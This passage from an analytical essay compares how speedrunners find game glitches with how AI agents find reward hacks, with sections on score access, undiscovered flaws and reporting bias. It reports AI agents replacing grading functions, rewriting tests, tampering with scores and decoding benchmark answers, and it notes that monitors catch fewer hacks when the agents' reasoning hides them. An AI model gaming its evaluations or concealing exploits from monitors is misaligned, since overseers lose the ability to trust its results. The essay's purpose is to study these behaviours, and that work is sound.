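The second claim is that people and AI systems both take a long time to find a loophole that requires several conditions if meeting only some of them gives no useful feedback. The two ACE glitches fit this claim best. The one in the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.* has ten conditions, and threecreepio met nearly all of them months before the glitch worked. Among the AI cases, box surfing took much longer to appear than the simpler use of ramps, though this was partly because the seekers had little use for it at first.

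The actor jump shows how much a visible signal can help players find a glitch. It requires three conditions, but players found it in two days. Kotzer mentions that dropping a bomb into the chest seemed to help launch Link, an effect players could see and try to improve.

SRM took 21 years to find even though it gave signals, such as crashes. A crash helps only someone who can work out its cause, and for SRM that required memory tools.

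The *Q\*bert* bug is an exception in the other direction, because one training run found it within ten hours even though nobody has reported any sign that leads towards it. The number of attempts may have made up for the lack of signs. The bug may also require fewer conditions than its rarity suggests.

Language-model agents have also carried out long chains of steps, as in the attack on Hugging Face. But these agents usually get feedback along the way, since most commands return a file, an error message or a refusal. Even with such feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely succeeded in decoding BrowseComp's answers.

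A better test would be a chain in which every step except the last looks like a failure. None of the language-model cases in the table involves such a chain, and an agent that gave up on one would leave no exploit to catalogue. The second claim therefore has much better support for people than for language models.

### Access to the score

The third claim is that a loophole's depth depends on what the searcher can reach. Changing the score should be extremely hard for a player with only a controller, but may be easy for an agent that can edit its tests.

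In speedrunning the clock is usually outside the game, so even a runner who uses arbitrary code execution (ACE) can't change it and can only make the game reach its ending sooner. *Code is Law* (Hemmingsen, 2020) describes a glitch in *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* that takes over the pointer that determines which code the game runs next. Runners use it to skip to the credits, which cut the record from about 53 minutes to 12. The equivalent glitch in *Super Mario Bros.* requires ten conditions to be met, whereas o3 simply replaced a grading function.

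This is the largest contrast in the table, but part of it comes from the rules of speedrunning. Players also have easy ways to change a game's state. In *Ocarina of Time*, lifting one side of the cartridge in the console can make Link glitch in useful ways. In some other games, a player could use a cheat code or command prompt to get the character through a wall. Hemmingsen explains that communities reject runs that use any of these methods. They are therefore missing from the list of speedrun glitches, and agents' exploits might look less unusual beside a list that included them.

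Runners also have more access when they search than when they compete. Hemmingsen notes that the rules forbid watching the game's memory during a run, but glitch hunters do it all the time beforehand. Groß and colleagues give the example of Reverse Bottle Adventure, an *Ocarina of Time* technique that relies on knowing the game's internal number for each item. Runners can learn these numbers from the code but must perform the technique with the controller. An agent often has the same access when it finds a loophole as when it uses it, so once it can write to the grader, it may not need to search again for a way to carry out its idea.

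A few cases don't fit. In the *Super Mario 64* race against Koopa the Quick, players got a time of zero seconds using only a controller and a chain of cannons. The evaluator was the game's clock, and players could exploit a flaw in it through ordinary movement. The bottle damage glitch also changes a value in memory without a long setup, at least in its simplest form, although it took 28 years to find.

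Agents with access to the score don't always tamper with it. In *Terminal Wrench*, they manipulated a timer, counter or score in only 6% of hacks, perhaps partly because some tasks gave them no chance to. Wu and Tang's two small models needed some training before they could successfully rewrite their tests. Access can make tampering quick, but an agent may still use a simpler loophole in the task first.

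### Flaws that nobody has found

All three claims rest on loopholes that someone found. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* uses ideas from the theory of computing to argue that the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities may be practically unlimited. If so, the known flaws could be very unrepresentative of the rest.

The order in which people found two known glitches doesn't depend on how many others exist. This answers the objection for a single comparison, but only partly for the first claim, which is about a whole class of flaws. Old games may contain many simple glitches that nobody has thought to try, and each late discovery of one, such as the bottle damage glitch, makes that more plausible.

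For AI systems, researchers could at least estimate what a search has missed, because they can count the attempts. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how the Good–Turing approach can also estimate the risk that would remain after further testing. Bercovich and colleagues recorded every attempt in their second stage, so someone could try this approach on reward hacks.

The answer would depend on what counts as a new kind of hack. The rarest of the researchers' eleven labels applies to 38 hacks. Since no label appears only once, the formula would give a zero chance of seeing a new one. But the researchers presumably chose the labels to cover the hacks they had already seen. They also say that the exploits are specific to individual tasks. If each distinct exploit counted as its own kind, many kinds might appear only once, and the estimated chance of finding a new one would be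 much higher.

### Searches that nobody measured

A loophole may have been discovered late only because nobody was looking for it earlier. Databases of software vulnerabilities have the same problem. Christey and Martin (2013), who maintained two such databases, describe an example in *Buying Into the Bias*. In 2008, one researcher with crude but effective methods caused a large spike in reports of symlink vulnerabilities, in which an attacker uses a link to direct a program to the wrong file. Anyone looking only at the totals might have concluded that programmers had suddenly begun to make this mistake.

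The number of reported flaws can also fall for reasons unrelated to the software. Another researcher had published many flaws in industrial control systems, but then started a business and kept new discoveries private as a competitive advantage.

The best response is to compare loopholes found in the same search. Largely the same group of players found the remake's glitches within the same few weeks. The hide-and-seek agents learned ramp use and box surfing in one course of training. Within a single run by Lyu and colleagues, all 14 patterns had the same number of training steps and the same judge. These comparisons keep effort roughly constant, but they can't show whether 14 years of play involved more searching than 380 million simulated games.

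### What gets reported

Famous glitches get more attention than dull ones, and security researchers have documented a similar bias in reports of software flaws. *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (2025) warns that people may report too many critical vulnerabilities because these attract attention or funding. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) notes that some software makers rarely register their flaws in the main public catalogue, while others mostly register severe ones. A low count may therefore reflect a company's reporting policy more than the security of its products. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found that some flaws never get an official number even though someone has published a demonstration of them.

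People also differ in what they count as one flaw. Christey and Martin point out that one database may give ten related flaws a single identifier while another gives each its own. Speedrunners could likewise count SRM as one glitch or count each of its uses separately.

This bias probably favours the second claim. A jump to the credits discovered after 39 years makes the news, but a two-step glitch that took just as long to find and saved no time may appear only on a wiki. Well-known cases would make long chains and late discovery seem more closely linked than they are. Adding discovery dates to the wiki list that Forward and colleagues used, which includes trivial glitches, would give a fairer test than sixteen well-known cases.

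Catalogues of AI exploits have a different gap, because they contain only the hacks that somebody caught. When Bercovich and colleagues rewrote agents' reasoning so that it no longer mentioned hacking, but left their actions unchanged, the share of hacks that a monitor caught fell from 82% to 62% at the same rate of false alarms. Detection fell most for trivial methods that happen to pass and for solutions that follow only the letter of the task, since both look a lot like honest work.

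Catalogues therefore probably miss many of the loopholes closest to ordinary behaviour. If so, the first claim may be truer of AI systems than the catalogues suggest. Experiments that check the answers separately largely avoid this problem. Lyu and colleagues used a program to identify correct answers, and it agreed with a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 responses. The other five were correct answers that the model hadn't put in a box. However, their detectors looked for only 14 patterns, so even this experiment could have missed an unfamiliar kind of exploit.

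### What the searchers already knew

A language model agent that fakes a result on its first attempt could be repeating an exploit described in its training data. If so, its speed is weak evidence of how hard the loophole is to discover. Most of the entries for language models in the table's last column are guesses, because outsiders can't check what a model was trained on.

Speedrunners rely on shared knowledge too. Hemmingsen argues that it matters more to speedrunning than individual skill does, and that routes and strategies belong to the community that developed them. Prior knowledge therefore affects when both speedrunners and AI systems find loopholes, though not necessarily equally.

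The agents in *CoastRunners*, *Q\*bert* and hide-and-seek learned only by playing, so they are the fairest match for players who are new to a game, but three cases can't settle much. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues is more informative because it controlled prior knowledge by planting the patterns in different amounts.

### Curiosity and status

Many people look for glitches that they don't expect to save any time. *The Speedrunning museum of accidents* (Scully-Blaker, 2018) compares speedrunners to curators who collect and exhibit a game's accidents. Some speedrunners play old versions of a game to preserve glitches that an update removed. Players also respect glitch hunting as part of knowing a game, so finding a glitch can bring status even if nobody uses it in a run.

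Escobar Lamanna (2019) observes that large groups of speedrunners do time-consuming work together for no measurable financial or traditional social gain. Backus links the search for glitches to the wish to master a game, uncover everything in it and belong to a community. This explanation comes from earlier research on players' motives, not from Backus's own six interviews.

Hemmingsen thinks the deepest value in speedrunning is subverting what the game's designers intended, above both knowledge and skill. That would explain why runners accept a glitch that skips a level but reject a cheat code that does the same thing, since the programmers put the cheat code there on purpose.

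An AI system trained only on a score has no comparable reason to keep working on a trick that doesn't raise the score. After Yosh removed the extra reward for neo-slides, the *Trackmania* agent stopped using them wherever they didn't make it faster. The *Super Mario Bros.* team, by contrast, spent most of a year on an ACE glitch that is slower than the normal route. The bottle damage glitch also excited runners before they knew whether it would save time. It needs either the slingshot or magic, and the usual route in the category that requires every dungeon skips both. The glitches people have found therefore probably include long chains that a search driven only by the score would have abandoned.

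We can reduce this difference by counting only glitches that runners have used to set records. Of the eight human cases, that leaves at least the actor jump, Ganondoor, SRM and the ACE glitch in the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2*. Among these, the glitch with the most conditions was still found last, and Ganondoor is still an exception. But curiosity may have helped even with these, since players used SRM for other purposes before anyone used it to jump to the credits.
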